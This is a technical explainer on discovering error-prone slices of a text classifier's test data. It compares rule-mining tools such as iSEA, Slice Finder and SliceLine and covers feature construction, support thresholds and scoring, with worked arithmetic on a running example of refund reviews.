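# Finding the Inputs a Text Classifier Gets Wrong: Rule Mining, Slice Discovery and Their Pitfalls

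## What an error-prone slice is and how a rule describes one

A text classifier sorts pieces of text into fixed categories, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, which is how often its answers match the ones people have supplied for a test set of examples. A classifier can have high accuracy and still do badly on a particular kind of input, such as reviews that mention a refund. A group of examples that share a property is a *slice* of the data (some papers write "subpopulation" or "subgroup"), and a slice is *error-prone* when the classifier's error rate is higher on it than on the rest of the data. *Slice discovery* is the automatic search for error-prone slices. Many of its methods describe a slice by a *rule*, which is one or more yes/no conditions joined by "and", such as "contains the word refund and is among the longest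 10% of documents".

### How an average hides a concentrated failure

Overall accuracy weights each slice by its share of the examples, so it can hide a high error rate in a small slice. If a classifier gets 60% of the texts wrong in a slice that makes up 1% of the test set, those mistakes lower overall accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, and measured performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of medical images.

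Classifiers built on current large language models have the same problem. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four of them on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short hateful and harmless texts. All four exceeded 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on hateful texts and the accuracy on harmless ones. HateCheck includes 421 sentence templates that each come in seven versions, differing only in the group they name. But on the hateful templates, two of the models missed attacks on women more often than the same attacks on other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In 2021, other researchers had reported the same gap in an older generation of classifiers.

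Choosing a model by its average accuracy can favor one that is less accurate on its worst slice. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) compared training methods on 450,000 online comments labeled for toxicity and for the demographic identities they mention. Standard training gave the highest average accuracy but the lowest accuracy on the group each method classified worst.

These comparisons were possible because someone had recorded which group each text was about. An ordinary test set of customer reviews has no such record, and its owner does not know which groups to compare.

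### What reading the mistakes can and cannot do

The usual remedy is to read some of the mistakes. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers that did this and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, about 85 on average, often less than 5% of the errors the model had made. The categories readers invent are also imprecise. When Wu and colleagues asked several experts to reproduce an error group from the same published description, the experts' groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. Readers also tend to settle on the explanation they had in mind before they started.

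A sample of mistakes has another problem, which more careful reading would not fix. Suppose a classifier got 1,000 of 10,000 reviews wrong, including 90 of the 600 that contain the word "refund". Someone who reads 85 of the mistakes at random will see about eight refund reviews. If refund reviews were no harder than the others, they would see about five. The difference is easy to miss, and the reader can't work out the expected number from the mistakes alone, because it depends on how common refund reviews are among all the reviews, including those the classifier got right.

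### The error label and the numbers that go with a rule

An automatic search counts over every example, right and wrong. It begins by giving each one an *error label*. For example number *i*, with prediction ŷᵢ and true label yᵢ,

eᵢ = 1 if ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ, and eᵢ = 0 if ŷᵢ = yᵢ.

*iSEA* (Yuan, Vig and Rajani, 2022) treats the search for error-prone slices as a second classification task, where the label to predict is eᵢ rather than the text's original category. A rule for this task, such as "if the text contains *refund*, expect an error", also describes a slice.

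Error labels should come from data the classifier did not train on. Deep-learning models fit their training data almost perfectly, so their few mistakes there carry little information about how they will do on new inputs, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out. Error labels also depend on correct annotations, because if an annotator mislabelled an example, a correct prediction counts as an error. Two of the three engineers who tried iSEA, the interactive tool that Yuan and colleagues built, suspected mislabelled examples in some of the slices they looked at.

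The refund reviews will serve as the running example. Their numbers are these:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline error rate (whole test set) | 1,000 / 10,000 | 10% |
| Support (share of examples that satisfy the rule) | 600 / 10,000 | 6% |
| Error rate inside the slice | 90 / 600 | 15% |
| Error rate outside the slice | 910 / 9,400 | 9.7% |
| Error gap (inside minus outside) | 15% − 9.7% | 5.3 points |

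Papers differ over what to compare a slice with. Yuan and colleagues use the baseline, which includes the slice's own errors. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, use the rest of the data. The two comparisons are linked by simple arithmetic:

slice error rate − baseline error rate = (1 − support) × error gap.

For the refund rule, this gives 0.94 × 5.3, or about 5 points, so the choice of convention barely matters. For a slice that covers half the data, the difference from the baseline is only half the error gap, so a threshold of "five points worse" than the baseline is equivalent to an error gap of ten points.

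The classifier is still right about 85% of refund reviews, and the rule covers only 90 of the 1,000 errors. The rule is therefore a poor predictor of errors, but that doesn't make it a bad description. *Supervised Descriptive Rule Discovery* (Kralj Novak, Lavrač and Webb, 2009) gives a small example from a survey of 14 people, five of whom disapproved of a proposal. The rule "men disapprove" was true of only four of the seven men, so it predicts poorly, but it covers four of the five people who disapproved. The refund rule is much weaker than that. At the baseline error rate, its 600 reviews would contain 60 errors, so the slice has 30 more than expected. Removing those 30 errors would raise overall accuracy from 90% to 90.3%.

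### Error rate, size and a readable description

A search can score thousands of rules this way and must then select which to show. Chung and colleagues, whose program Slice Finder does this for tables of data, want slices that are problematic, large and interpretable, but these aims conflict. In their census example, a model that predicts income did worst on people with doctorates, with a loss of 0.56 against 0.35 overall (loss here is a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability). But only about 400 of the 30,000 people had doctorates. The loss for the 20,000 men was lower, at 0.41.

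Researchers often fold the error rate and the size into one score. Atzmueller (2015), in *Subgroup Discovery*, gives the common form, which for errors reads

score = nᵃ × (slice error rate − baseline error rate),

where n is the number of examples in the slice and *a* is a number from 0 to 1 that the analyst picks. At *a* = 0 size counts for nothing. At *a* = 1 the score is the number of errors beyond what the baseline would lead one to expect, 30 for the refund rule; divided by the size of the whole test set, it is a standard measure with the name weighted relative accuracy. Here is the refund rule next to two invented competitors:

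| Slice | Reviews | Errors | Error rate | Score, *a* = 0 | Score, *a* = ½ | Score, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broad rule | 5,000 | 550 | 11% | 0.01 | 0.71 | **50** |
| "contains refund" | 600 | 90 | 15% | 0.05 | **1.22** | 30 |
| A narrow rule | 30 | 9 | 30% | **0.20** | 1.10 | 6 |

Each of the three ranks first under one setting. The right setting depends on whether the developer wants to remove the most errors or find the inputs the classifier treats worst, and the data can't determine that. Chung and colleagues are wary of any such weighting because it is unclear how much size should count relative to loss. They would rather have the user fix either size or loss and search on the other.

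The narrow rule's nine errors, where one would expect three, may also be luck. Slice Finder and iSEA both screen for this with a p-value. *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016) informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the observed one.

Readability is harder to put into a formula, and the usual stand-in is the number of conditions. In a typical case from *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), an audit of language-model failures, a rule with two conditions ("long chain" present and "target late" absent) picked out a slice with an 88% error rate. Adding a third condition ("flat format" absent) raised the error rate to 95%, but the longer rule is harder to act on and cannot cover more examples than the shorter one. The paper presents both rules as candidates, not as confirmed findings. Counting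 conditions is only a rough measure of readability. One of the engineers who tried iSEA struggled with rules about prepositions, even though a rule about the word "of" would need only one condition.

### Starting from a description or from a group

Rule mining starts with a set of conditions and then counts the errors among the examples that satisfy them. Alternatively, an algorithm can group the examples by similarity, usually using a neural network's learned numerical representations. One then picks the groups with many errors and works out what their members have in common. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), which deals with images, calls the two approaches "tag-then-slice" and "slice-then-tag".

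A rule defines a slice exactly. A review either contains "refund" or it does not, and anyone can apply the same test to next month's reviews. A cluster has no such definition, so any label for it is a summary that fits some members better than others. Chen and colleagues cite automatic descriptions as unhelpful as "a photo of skiing at sandal". Chung and colleagues, who tried clustering as a baseline for Slice Finder, complained that members of a cluster can still vary widely in their features, so someone has to go through them by hand.

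Rules are clear, but they have two drawbacks. The number of possible combinations grows very fast with the number of conditions, and a search can find only slices that its conditions can express. Sarcastic reviews, for example, might well form an error-prone slice, but no single word marks sarcasm. A clustering method might group these reviews together if the learned representation places them near one another.

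### From shopping baskets to misclassified sentences

Rule mining began as a way to analyze supermarket purchases. In *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993) treated each purchase as a list of yes/no entries, one for each product, and looked for regularities such as "90% of the customers who buy bread and butter also buy milk". They called the 90% the rule's confidence. The same method produces error rules for a text classifier when the entries stand for words instead of products and the rule predicts "the classifier was wrong" instead of milk. The confidence of an error rule is the slice's error rate.

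The meaning of "support" has changed since Agrawal and colleagues defined it as the share of purchases that contained everything in the rule, including the milk. By their definition, the refund rule has a support of 0.9%, for the 90 reviews that both mention a refund and are errors. In papers on error slices, including iSEA, support generally means the size of the slice, which is 6% here. A minimum support of 5% would therefore keep the rule only under the newer definition. "Lift" also has two meanings. Some papers use it for the error gap, but in association-rule mining it is a ratio, here 15% divided by 10%, or 1.5.

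Later in the 1990s Willi Klösgen and Stefan Wrobel defined *subgroup discovery* as the task of finding groups in a population that are as large as possible and in which a property of interest is distributed most unusually. If that property is the error label, subgroup discovery is the search for error-prone slices. *Robust subgroup discovery* (Proença, Grünwald and colleagues, 2021) describes the task as a generalisation of association-rule mining. Kralj Novak and colleagues showed that two neighbouring fields, contrast set mining and emerging pattern mining, had been working on essentially the same task using different terms, which helps explain why the literature has so many names for a slice.

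Slice Finder brought the idea to checking machine-learning models, for tables with columns such as age, occupation and education. Two methods published in 2022 applied it to text. iSEA builds conditions from words and short phrases. In one of its worked scenarios, a model was trained on government documents and tested on travel writing, and "island" topped the list of error-prone tokens. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) introduced PREMISE, which looks for a small set of word patterns that together characterise the errors. Its opening example is a system that answers questions about pictures and goes wrong when "how" and "many" occur together, which suggests that it cannot count. Hedderich and colleagues also noted that Slice Finder had been evaluated on data with fewer than 50 features. In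 their own experiments, it did not scale well to text, where every word in the vocabulary is a possible condition.

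## How text is turned into conditions

A review is a string of characters, without the ready-made columns of a census table, such as age, occupation and education. Before a search can begin, someone has to decide which yes/no questions to ask about each review. The answers become the columns of a table, and the search can use only this table.

### Tokens, concepts and high-level features

Yuan and colleagues give iSEA three kinds of feature. A *token* is one word or a run of two or three words ("want", "want to", "want to be"), and the condition is whether it occurs in the text. iSEA's rules are built mainly from tokens because they carry meaning and can describe a wide range of slices. A *concept* is a set of related tokens, such as "she, her, hers" or a list of country names, and the condition is whether the text contains any of them. *High-level features* are numbers computed from the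 whole text: its length, how many adjectives it has or, when the classifier compares two sentences, how many words the sentences share.

The automatic search uses only tokens and high-level features. Users build concepts themselves to test something they already suspect. In one worked scenario, a product manager notices that a Twitter sentiment model does badly on tweets with a high share of pronouns, and builds three pronoun concepts to look for a gender difference. Tweets with female pronouns have a higher error rate than those with male pronouns, but the ranges of plausible error rates overlap. If nobody groups a set of words into a concept, the search can find only the words that are common enough on their own, one at a time.

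### One review as a row of answers

Take an invented review: "Asked for a refund in May. Still waiting, which is just great." Ignoring punctuation, it has 12 words, 11 pairs of neighbouring words and 10 runs of three, so 33 token conditions are true of it. Every other token in the test set gets a "no". Here are a few of the columns, with made-up cut-offs for the numbers:

| Condition | Kind | Value |
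|---|---|---|
| contains "refund" | token | yes |
| contains "for a refund" | token | yes |
| contains "not" | token | no |
| contains any of "great, excellent, wonderful" | concept | yes |
| length is low (under 15 words) | high-level | yes |
| length is high (over 180 words) | high-level | no |
| number of adjectives is high (over 12) | high-level | no |

The 10,000 reviews of the running example give a table with 10,000 such rows, and the error label is one more column.

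### Cutting numbers into low, medium and high

A condition such as "length over 23 words" means little to someone who doesn't know whether 23 words is long for this kind of text. Yuan and colleagues therefore cut each high-level feature at its 10th and 90th percentiles, so that about the lowest tenth of documents count as "low", the highest tenth as "high" and the rest as "medium". This separates the extreme cases, which they consider important for error analysis, from the rest.

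The large middle group can hide a failure. Suppose the classifier gets 30% of reviews wrong in a narrow band of lengths near the middle, which holds 1,000 of the 10,000 reviews, and the other 700 errors are spread evenly over the remaining 9,000. The "medium" group then has an error rate of 10.6%, too close to the 10% baseline to attract attention. Small counts cause a different problem. If a third of the texts contain no adjectives, the 10th percentile is zero, so "low" covers a third of the texts if the boundary value counts as low and none of them if it doesn't.

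Grouping ratings into a few categories can also produce rules that are hard to use. In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) reduced an airline survey's five-point ratings to "not satisfied", "neutral" and "satisfied", then had 13 data scientists try a subgroup-search tool on the data. Four of them found rules about neutral ratings hard to act on, and wanted to leave that value out or group the ratings differently.

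### The ban on absent words

iSEA's automatic rules never use the absence of a word, as in "does not contain blue". (The condition "contains not" is still allowed, since "not" is a token like any other.) Yuan and colleagues argue that rules about absence are difficult to link to an idea a person can interpret, or to a way of improving the model.

The absence of a rare word also can never, on its own, describe a slice much worse than average. The condition "does not contain refund" covers 9,400 of the 10,000 reviews, so even if all 1,000 errors were among them, the error rate would be only 10.6%, compared with 10% overall. Allowing absence also makes the search much larger. Sivaraman and colleagues count more than 1.3 million possible rules of up to three conditions for just 100 features with two values each. If only "yes" values could appear in a rule, there would be 166,750.

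These arguments are weaker for common words and for combinations. If a classifier has learned to recognise complaints by words like "not" and "never", it would miss complaints without them, such as "The zip broke on day two". These complaints all lack negation words, but the words they do contain vary.

Other search tools do allow absent properties. The first rule that Divisi returned for a model predicting income from census data covered married people with no capital gains or losses. They made up 38% of the data, and the model's error rate on them was 25.3%, against 11.6% overall. The two-condition rule with an 88% error rate in *Measurement Under Selection* also relied on an absent property. An absent property can be the part of a rule that someone can act on. *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (Balek, Sýkora and colleagues, 2024) searched for changes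 that would improve the grades experts give to research articles. One of its rules applies to abstracts that have low novelty and don't address replicability, and the remedy is to address replicability.

iSEA's numeric features can also express absence. In the test on travel writing, the high-level feature with the highest error rate was low word overlap between the two sentences. Yuan and colleagues concede that the ban on absence conditions may be unnecessary for data other than text. For text, a reasonable compromise would be to allow absence conditions only for common tokens, or only alongside a condition that something is present.

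### What the yes/no coding of words loses

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the main weakness of tokens with a pair of sentences. "This is not her best work" is a criticism. "This is her best work, not to be missed" is praise. All six words of the criticism also occur in the praise, so any combination of single words that picks out the criticism picks out the praise as well. (If absent words were allowed, "does not contain missed" would separate them, for a silly reason.)

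Longer tokens recover some of the word order. "Is not" and "not her" occur only in the criticism. But a token spans at most three words, so none can include both "not" and "best" in "not, I'm sorry to say, her best work". A phrase as specific as "not her best" will also rarely appear in 5% of the test set, the minimum support that iSEA requires.

Conditions based on single words also lose information when a word has several senses. "Return" can mean sending a product back or coming to a hotel again. If the classifier misclassified 25% of the reviews that used one sense and 5% of those that used the other, and both senses were equally common, the reviews matching the rule "contains return" would have an error rate of 15%, which isn't the rate for either sense.

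Different spellings or forms of a word can split a group. If 200 of the 600 refund reviews had "refunded" or "refnd" instead, the token "refund" would cover only 4% of the test set and drop out of the search. Yuan and colleagues' published code includes lemmatization, which reduces words to their dictionary form and can join "refunded" to "refund", but it isn't designed to repair misspellings. One of the engineers who tried iSEA asked for regular expressions, search patterns that can match several spellings at once.

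Function words are harder to handle. After one of the engineers struggled with rules about prepositions, Yuan and colleagues replied that "from" and "after" can point to reasoning about place and time, while other prepositions may be noise to filter out. But a filter could discard a real failure. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that judged "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on" to be grammatical, despite the mistaken second "on". A filter would probably remove that word, and even without a filter, the column would record only that "on" occurs, which is also true of the correct sentence.

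### Failures that no word marks

The review about the refund in May is sarcastic, but nothing in its row links it to other sarcastic reviews the classifier may get wrong.

Missing inferences pose a similar problem. "Island" was the top token in the travel-writing test, but the sentences containing it had different problems. In one, the model may not have connected a botanical estate with flowers. In another, it may not have known that Milos is not in Africa. A third depended on the link between a financial center and banks, which has nothing to do with islands. The search reported "island" because it had a column for that word but no column for whether a sentence requires a fact that the text doesn't state.

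Many suspected failures are hard to express as a simple program. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) reviewed published lists of them in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* and found this was true of four of the eight hypotheses about one group of sentence-comparison models, and of 32 of the 41 behaviours in a set of tests for language models. One of the 32 was that an author's own opinion should count for more than opinions the author reports. They also found that nearly all the slices in 20 popular text projects, on a site where developers share model evaluations, came from existing labels or simple computations such as text length. Developers may be choosing slices that are easy to compute, so the scarcity of subtler slices in such collections is not evidence that subtler failures are rare.

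Even an ordinary topic can be hard to capture with keywords. Yang and colleagues searched a set of short hotel reviews for those about the hotel's location. Searching for the word "location" found 5.9% of them. They then read 30% of the location reviews and wrote a pattern that also covered "walk", "far from", "close to", "neighborhood" and "near". This pattern found 65%, but they suspected that it was too closely fitted to the examples they had read.

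### Word clusters and linguistic features

Grouping words automatically removes the need to think of each list in advance. For a collection of prompts to language models, Sivaraman and colleagues clustered the words using a word embedding, a numerical representation that places words with similar uses near each other. They kept 5,000 clusters and asked of each prompt whether it contained any word from each one. One cluster held "phishing", "ddos" and "botnet", and another held quantifiers such as "any", "some" and "few". (PREMISE also has either-or groups of words, but builds them during its search.)

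The clusters make slices larger, but not always easier to interpret. For a model that predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews, one of Divisi's rules combined three clusters: "back, follow, following", "years, year" and "said, told, asked, thought, knew". The model was off by three stars or more on 5.1% of the reviews that matched the rule, compared with 0.63% of all reviews. However, the rule gives a developer little idea of what the matching reviews are about. They may describe long disputes, but someone would have to read them to find out. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the choice and clustering of words can greatly affect how meaningful the rules are.

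Hua and colleagues went beyond vocabulary. Their benchmark, DEIM, has a fixed list of 38 linguistic features:

| Type | Number | Examples | How DEIM detects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 3 | length, word frequency, foreign words | from the characters and words |
| Syntactic | 16 | negation, passive voice, comparison, several prepositions, depth of the sentence's parse tree | with a program that analyses grammar |
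| Pragmatic | 19 | gender or religion of people mentioned, sentiment, toxicity, number of places named | with models trained for each task |

Some features are yes/no and others are matters of degree. For example, "long-distance dependency", which no token could express, measures how far apart grammatically connected words are, as in "The video which I thought John told us you recommended was really terrific".

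Hua and colleagues use the list to explain slices that a clustering method, Edisa, has already found. A feature counts as an explanation only if it is significantly more common or stronger inside the slice than outside, because they reason that the presence of such features usually complicates a sentence. Much like iSEA's ban on absent words, this means length could not explain a slice of unusually short sentences. The list has no entry for sarcasm or missing world knowledge, and "contains negation" is presumably true of both "best work" sentences, so it would not distinguish them. The grammar program and the trained models also make mistakes, which become wrong values in the table.

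### Labelling concepts with a language model

A language model can answer questions that no word list covers. In Yang and colleagues' tool, SemSlicer, a user enters a concept and a language model answers a question such as "Is the text related to location?" for every text. The answers form a new yes/no column. Yang and colleagues estimated that one column for 6,000 online comments would cost $0.26 to $1.70 without human help, compared with $432 for paid annotators.

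The best automatic version found far more of the hotel reviews about location than the keyword "location" did. Its F1 score on that slice was 83%, while the keyword, which found only 5.9% of the reviews, could not have scored above about 11%. (F1 combines the share of the texts put in a slice that belong there with the share of the slice's texts that were found.) Across 26 slices, F1 averaged 72% and ranged from 95% for short test sentences about Muslims to 30% for online comments that mention men. Some of the apparent mistakes were the annotators', since Yang and colleagues reread 40 texts that the model had supposedly put in a slice by mistake and judged that 24 of them did belong there.

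If the remaining labelling mistakes are random, they shrink the error gap. Suppose a language model labels reviews as "asks for money back", and 40% of the reviews it gives this label don't ask for money back but have the typical error rate of 9.7%. A true error rate of 15% would then appear as 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 9.7%, or 12.9%. Mistakes that aren't random can create a gap where there is none, because texts that the labelling model gets wrong may also be harder for the classifier. SemSlicer found all seven slices on which a classifier was significantly less accurate than average, but it also wrongly flagged one other slice, test sentences about gay people. The classifier's accuracy was 70.6% on the true slice and 63.8% on the slice as SemSlicer had labelled it.

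SemSlicer's labels came from flan-t5-xxl, a model released in 2022. Current models probably label better, but that may not be enough. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used labels from 18 language models to test 2,361 social science hypotheses, many of them about differences between groups of texts. When checked against human labels, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the strongest models and about half with small models. Missed differences were more common than false ones. The risk was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance, where many small error gaps are likely to fall. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when human and model labels were mixed without correction.

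Checking some of the labels by hand is therefore worthwhile, and software can help choose which ones. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* by Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) describes an algorithm that selects examples for labeling, mainly those with the least certain predictions. On several slices of toxic comments, it reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available labels for slice membership.

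A labelled concept may also measure something other than its name suggests. Balek and colleagues had a language model mark research abstracts for grammatical errors, and its marks correlated only weakly (0.14) with those of a standard grammar checker. Yet of the two, just the language model's marks were related to the grades that experts gave the articles. The model had detected something relevant, but a rule containing "grammar errors: yes" might lead a developer to look for the wrong thing. The user's wording can also cause a mismatch. A researcher working with Yang and colleagues asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher had wanted texts about imbalances of power, and mostly agreed with the slices after changing the question.

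Language models can also propose the conditions. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) prompts a model to name the features of a text that distinguish the questions an AI system gets wrong from those it gets right, and forbids vague words such as "complex" and "ambiguous". This can produce a condition for a failure that nobody anticipated, but testing that condition fairly requires examples that were not used to propose it.

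*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) starts from the wrong answers instead. A language model works out what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement. The method then sorts the failures into named categories, which can include missing inferences. But these categories describe the answer, not the input, so they can't serve as conditions for picking out difficult reviews before the classifier gets them wrong.

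## How the search finds candidate rules

Once every text is a row of yes/no answers, checking a single rule is easy, but there are a great many possible rules. A vocabulary of 500 tokens gives 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million triples. With 2,000 tokens, there are about 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion triples. A practical search has to skip most of these, and how it chooses which to skip determines which rules it can find.

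### What a minimum support rules out

Adding a condition to a rule can remove examples from its slice but never add any. In the running example, 600 of the 10,000 reviews contain "refund", so at most 600 contain both "refund" and "waiting". If the analyst wants slices of at least 500 reviews (iSEA's 5% minimum) and only 300 contain "voucher", the search can skip every rule that includes "voucher" without missing any slice that is large enough.

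This minimum removes many candidates in text data, because most words are rare. A review of 50 words contains at most 147 different tokens of one to three words. If all 10,000 reviews were that long, their rows would hold at most 1.47 million "yes" answers. A token needs 500 of those to reach the minimum, so at most 2,940 tokens could reach it, however large the vocabulary. The real number would be much lower, because very common words account for many of the "yes" answers. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) reports an extreme case in advertising data with 192 million rows, where only 209 of 75.6 million features had enough support.

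The error rate can't be used in the same way, because it may rise or fall when a condition is added. Here is an invented case:

| Slice | Reviews | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains "great" | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| contains "waiting" | 1,500 | 150 | 10% |
| contains both | 500 | 125 | 25% |

Each word on its own has exactly the baseline error rate, so a search that dropped unremarkable words early would never reach the pair.

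The *number* of errors, however, can't rise as conditions are added, so any narrower version of the refund rule has at most 90 errors. Under a 5% minimum, it must also cover at least 500 reviews, which limits its error rate to 18%. No search can therefore isolate a severe failure confined to 100 of the refund reviews.

### Filtering the words with a random forest

In iSEA, Yuan and colleagues shrink the vocabulary before combining anything. They first train a random forest to predict the error label. A decision tree sorts examples through a series of yes/no questions, each chosen to best separate errors from correct predictions at that point. A random forest is a collection of such trees, usually each trained on a different random sample of the examples, with a random subset of features available for each question. iSEA limits each tree to three successive questions per example, which speeds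 up training.

The second step keeps the features with non-zero importance, meaning those that helped at least one tree separate errors from correct predictions. This usually leaves fewer than 500 tokens. The short list of high-level features can skip the first two steps. In the third step, the program directly measures the error rate for each remaining feature and for combinations of two or three, although Yuan and colleagues elsewhere limit rules to two conditions. It keeps slices that cover at least 5% of the data and have an error rate above the baseline. The fourth step computes a p-value and a 95% confidence interval for each slice.

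The refund rule passes the third step easily, with 6% support and a 15% error rate. But the error threshold is so low that around half of the slices unrelated to the errors would exceed the baseline by chance, so the significance tests do most of the screening.

Yuan and colleagues use the forest only as a filter because rules read directly off a tree would break their principles, such as the ban on rules that require a word to be absent. Still, a word that the forest drops can't be recovered later, and the forest can drop words that should have been kept.

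A word may matter only in combination with another. Splitting the reviews on "great" first produces two groups with the same 10% error rate, so that split doesn't help predict errors. If random sampling happens to put "great" near the top of a tree, "waiting" becomes a very useful next split, because it separates a 25% error rate from a 5% one. Whether the search finds the pair therefore depends partly on luck.

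It also depends on the number of trees. A tree three questions deep contains at most seven questions, so a forest of 100 trees can use at most 700 different features. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, at least 19,300 would have zero importance, even if they were related to the errors.

Correlated words are another problem. If "customer" and "service" nearly always occur together, a tree that has already split on one gains little by splitting on the other. The forest may keep only one of them, and not necessarily the one more meaningful to a developer. Choosing features at random reduces this problem, because some trees are built without the word that would otherwise be chosen. Even so, a word's absence from iSEA's list is weak evidence that the classifier handles it well.

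The filter also lets through words that mark *easy* texts. If the classifier is nearly always right about reviews containing "excellent", that word helps a tree too. This does little harm, because the direct measurement in the third step removes such words.

The forest may not be needed for rules of two conditions. Even the 2,940 tokens from the generous estimate above would give only 4.3 million pairs, few enough to count directly, and a filter based on support alone would have kept both "great" and "waiting". Rules of three conditions would require far more counting, since there would be over 4 billion triples.

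### Slice Finder's tree and lattice

Slice Finder has two searches. The first also trains a decision tree on the classifier's mistakes, but uses the tree's groups directly as slices. It starts with all the examples and splits each group in two, one level at a time. At each level, it looks for *problematic* slices, which have a large enough gap in loss (relative to how much the losses vary) and pass a significance test. It stops once it has as many slices as the user requested or has nothing left to split.

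A tree divides the data into separate groups, so it can't return two slices that partly overlap. If it splits on "refund" first, every later rule includes either "contains refund" or "does not contain refund", and the tree can no longer produce the rule "contains waiting" by itself.

Chung and colleagues saw the effect in their census data. The tree's top slice was people married to a civilian spouse, 14,065 of them. The rules for its next four slices all began with "not married to a civilian spouse" and had at least four conditions, and two of these slices contained only seven and five people. (This comparison left out the significance tests.)

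The second search works through a *lattice*, which arranges all possible rules by their number of conditions and links each rule to the longer rules made by adding one more. The search measures all single conditions first, then pairs, then triples. It reports each problematic slice and adds another condition only to the others.

Chung and colleagues illustrate this with three abstract features, one of which has two values. The same example works for reviews if the features are "contains refund", length (short or long) and "contains great". Suppose the user wants two slices. For simplicity, a slice counts as problematic here if its error gap is at least five percentage points.

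| Conditions | Slice | Reviews | Errors | Error gap (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund | 600 | 90 | 5.3 | reported, not extended |
| 1 | short | 1,000 | 110 | 1.1 | extended |
| 1 | long | 1,000 | 90 | −1.1 | extended |
| 1 | great | 2,000 | 200 | 0 | extended |
| 2 | short and great | 300 | 75 | 15.5 | reported |
| 2 | long and great | 200 | 18 | −1.0 | not reported |

No review is both short and long, so the search discards that pair. It now has its two slices and stops. It found "short and great" even though neither condition looked bad alone, a slice that iSEA's forest might have missed.

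But the search never measured "refund and great", because that slice lies inside one it had already reported. Chung and colleagues reason that the narrower slice is smaller and harder to interpret. Sagadeeva and Boehm object that skipping such slices may hide the most interesting ones, those with large errors. Suppose 60 of the 90 refund errors fall in the 100 refund reviews that also contain "great". The error rate is 60% in those reviews and 6% in the other 500, which is below the average. A developer who saw only "contains refund" would work on the wrong problem. With a slightly higher threshold of six points, the search would have extended the refund rule, so it is worth running the search at several thresholds, which Slice Finder lets users set with a slider.

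Chung and colleagues compared the two searches on synthetic data, where they planted slices by flipping each label in them with 50% probability. The lattice search recovered these slices more accurately than the tree did. In the census data, the lattice search's top five slices each had a single condition. They were not five separate findings because some overlapped: one contained married people, another husbands and a third wives.

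On the census data, which search was faster depended on how many slices the user asked for. The tree search was faster for fewer than five. Beyond that, it had to grow many levels, and the lattice search was faster. At about 70 slices, the lattice search ran out of single conditions and had to start testing pairs, which made the tree search faster again.

Chung and colleagues also ran both searches on a sample of 1/128 of the census data, or roughly 230 people. The searches took about a hundredth of the time and still reached an accuracy of 0.88 relative to their results on the full data. Sampling works for slices as large as the married people, who would number around 110 in such a sample. But one of the lattice search's top five slices, people with a capital gain of exactly 4,386, had only 67 members in the full data, and a sample of this size would include an average of about 0.5 of them.

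### SliceLine's score

Slice Finder always prefers rules with fewer conditions and stops when it has enough of them. Sagadeeva and Boehm instead give every slice a score and look for the highest:

score = α × (slice error rate / baseline error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (N / slice size − 1).

Here N is the number of examples in the whole test set and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The first part raises the score of slices with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The whole test set scores 0, and SliceLine reports only slices that score above 0.

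The weight can change the ranking completely. These are the three slices compared earlier under a different score, with the winner at each setting in bold:

| Slice | Reviews | Error rate | α = 0.5 | α = 0.95 | α = 0.99 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broad rule | 5,000 | 11% | **−0.45** | **0.05** | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| "contains refund" | 600 | 15% | −7.58 | −0.31 | **0.34** | 0.48 |
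| A narrow rule | 30 | 30% | −165.17 | −14.72 | −1.34 | **1.67** |

At α = 0.99, the refund rule scores highest, at 0.34, and the broad rule is second, at 0.09. The narrow rule would score highest at α = 0.999, but SliceLine's default minimum size (1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger) excludes it.

No slice can score above zero at α = 0.5. For example, a slice that holds a twentieth of the data can have at most 20 times the baseline error rate, which happens when it contains every error, and the penalty for its size then equals the reward. Sagadeeva and Boehm describe 0.5 as balanced and list it as the default in their algorithm, but most of their experiments use 0.95. Even that is too low for the refund rule, which scores above zero only when α exceeds about 0.97. Finding moderate error gaps in small slices requires an α very close to 1.

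The score also lets the search skip rules safely. Suppose α = 0.95 and each slice must contain at least 100 reviews. Any extension of the refund rule has at most 90 errors, so it can score at most 2.65, with 90 errors in 100 reviews. If the user wants four slices and the search already has four that score higher, it can skip every extension of the refund rule. It will still return the slices with the highest scores, which Slice Finder doesn't guarantee.

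How much this saves depends on the data. In two of Sagadeeva and Boehm's datasets, many columns were so strongly correlated that even long rules covered large slices, so the researchers had to stop the search at three or four conditions per rule. In the advertising data, which had 209 usable features, searching for rules with up to six conditions took less than 45 minutes on a computer cluster.

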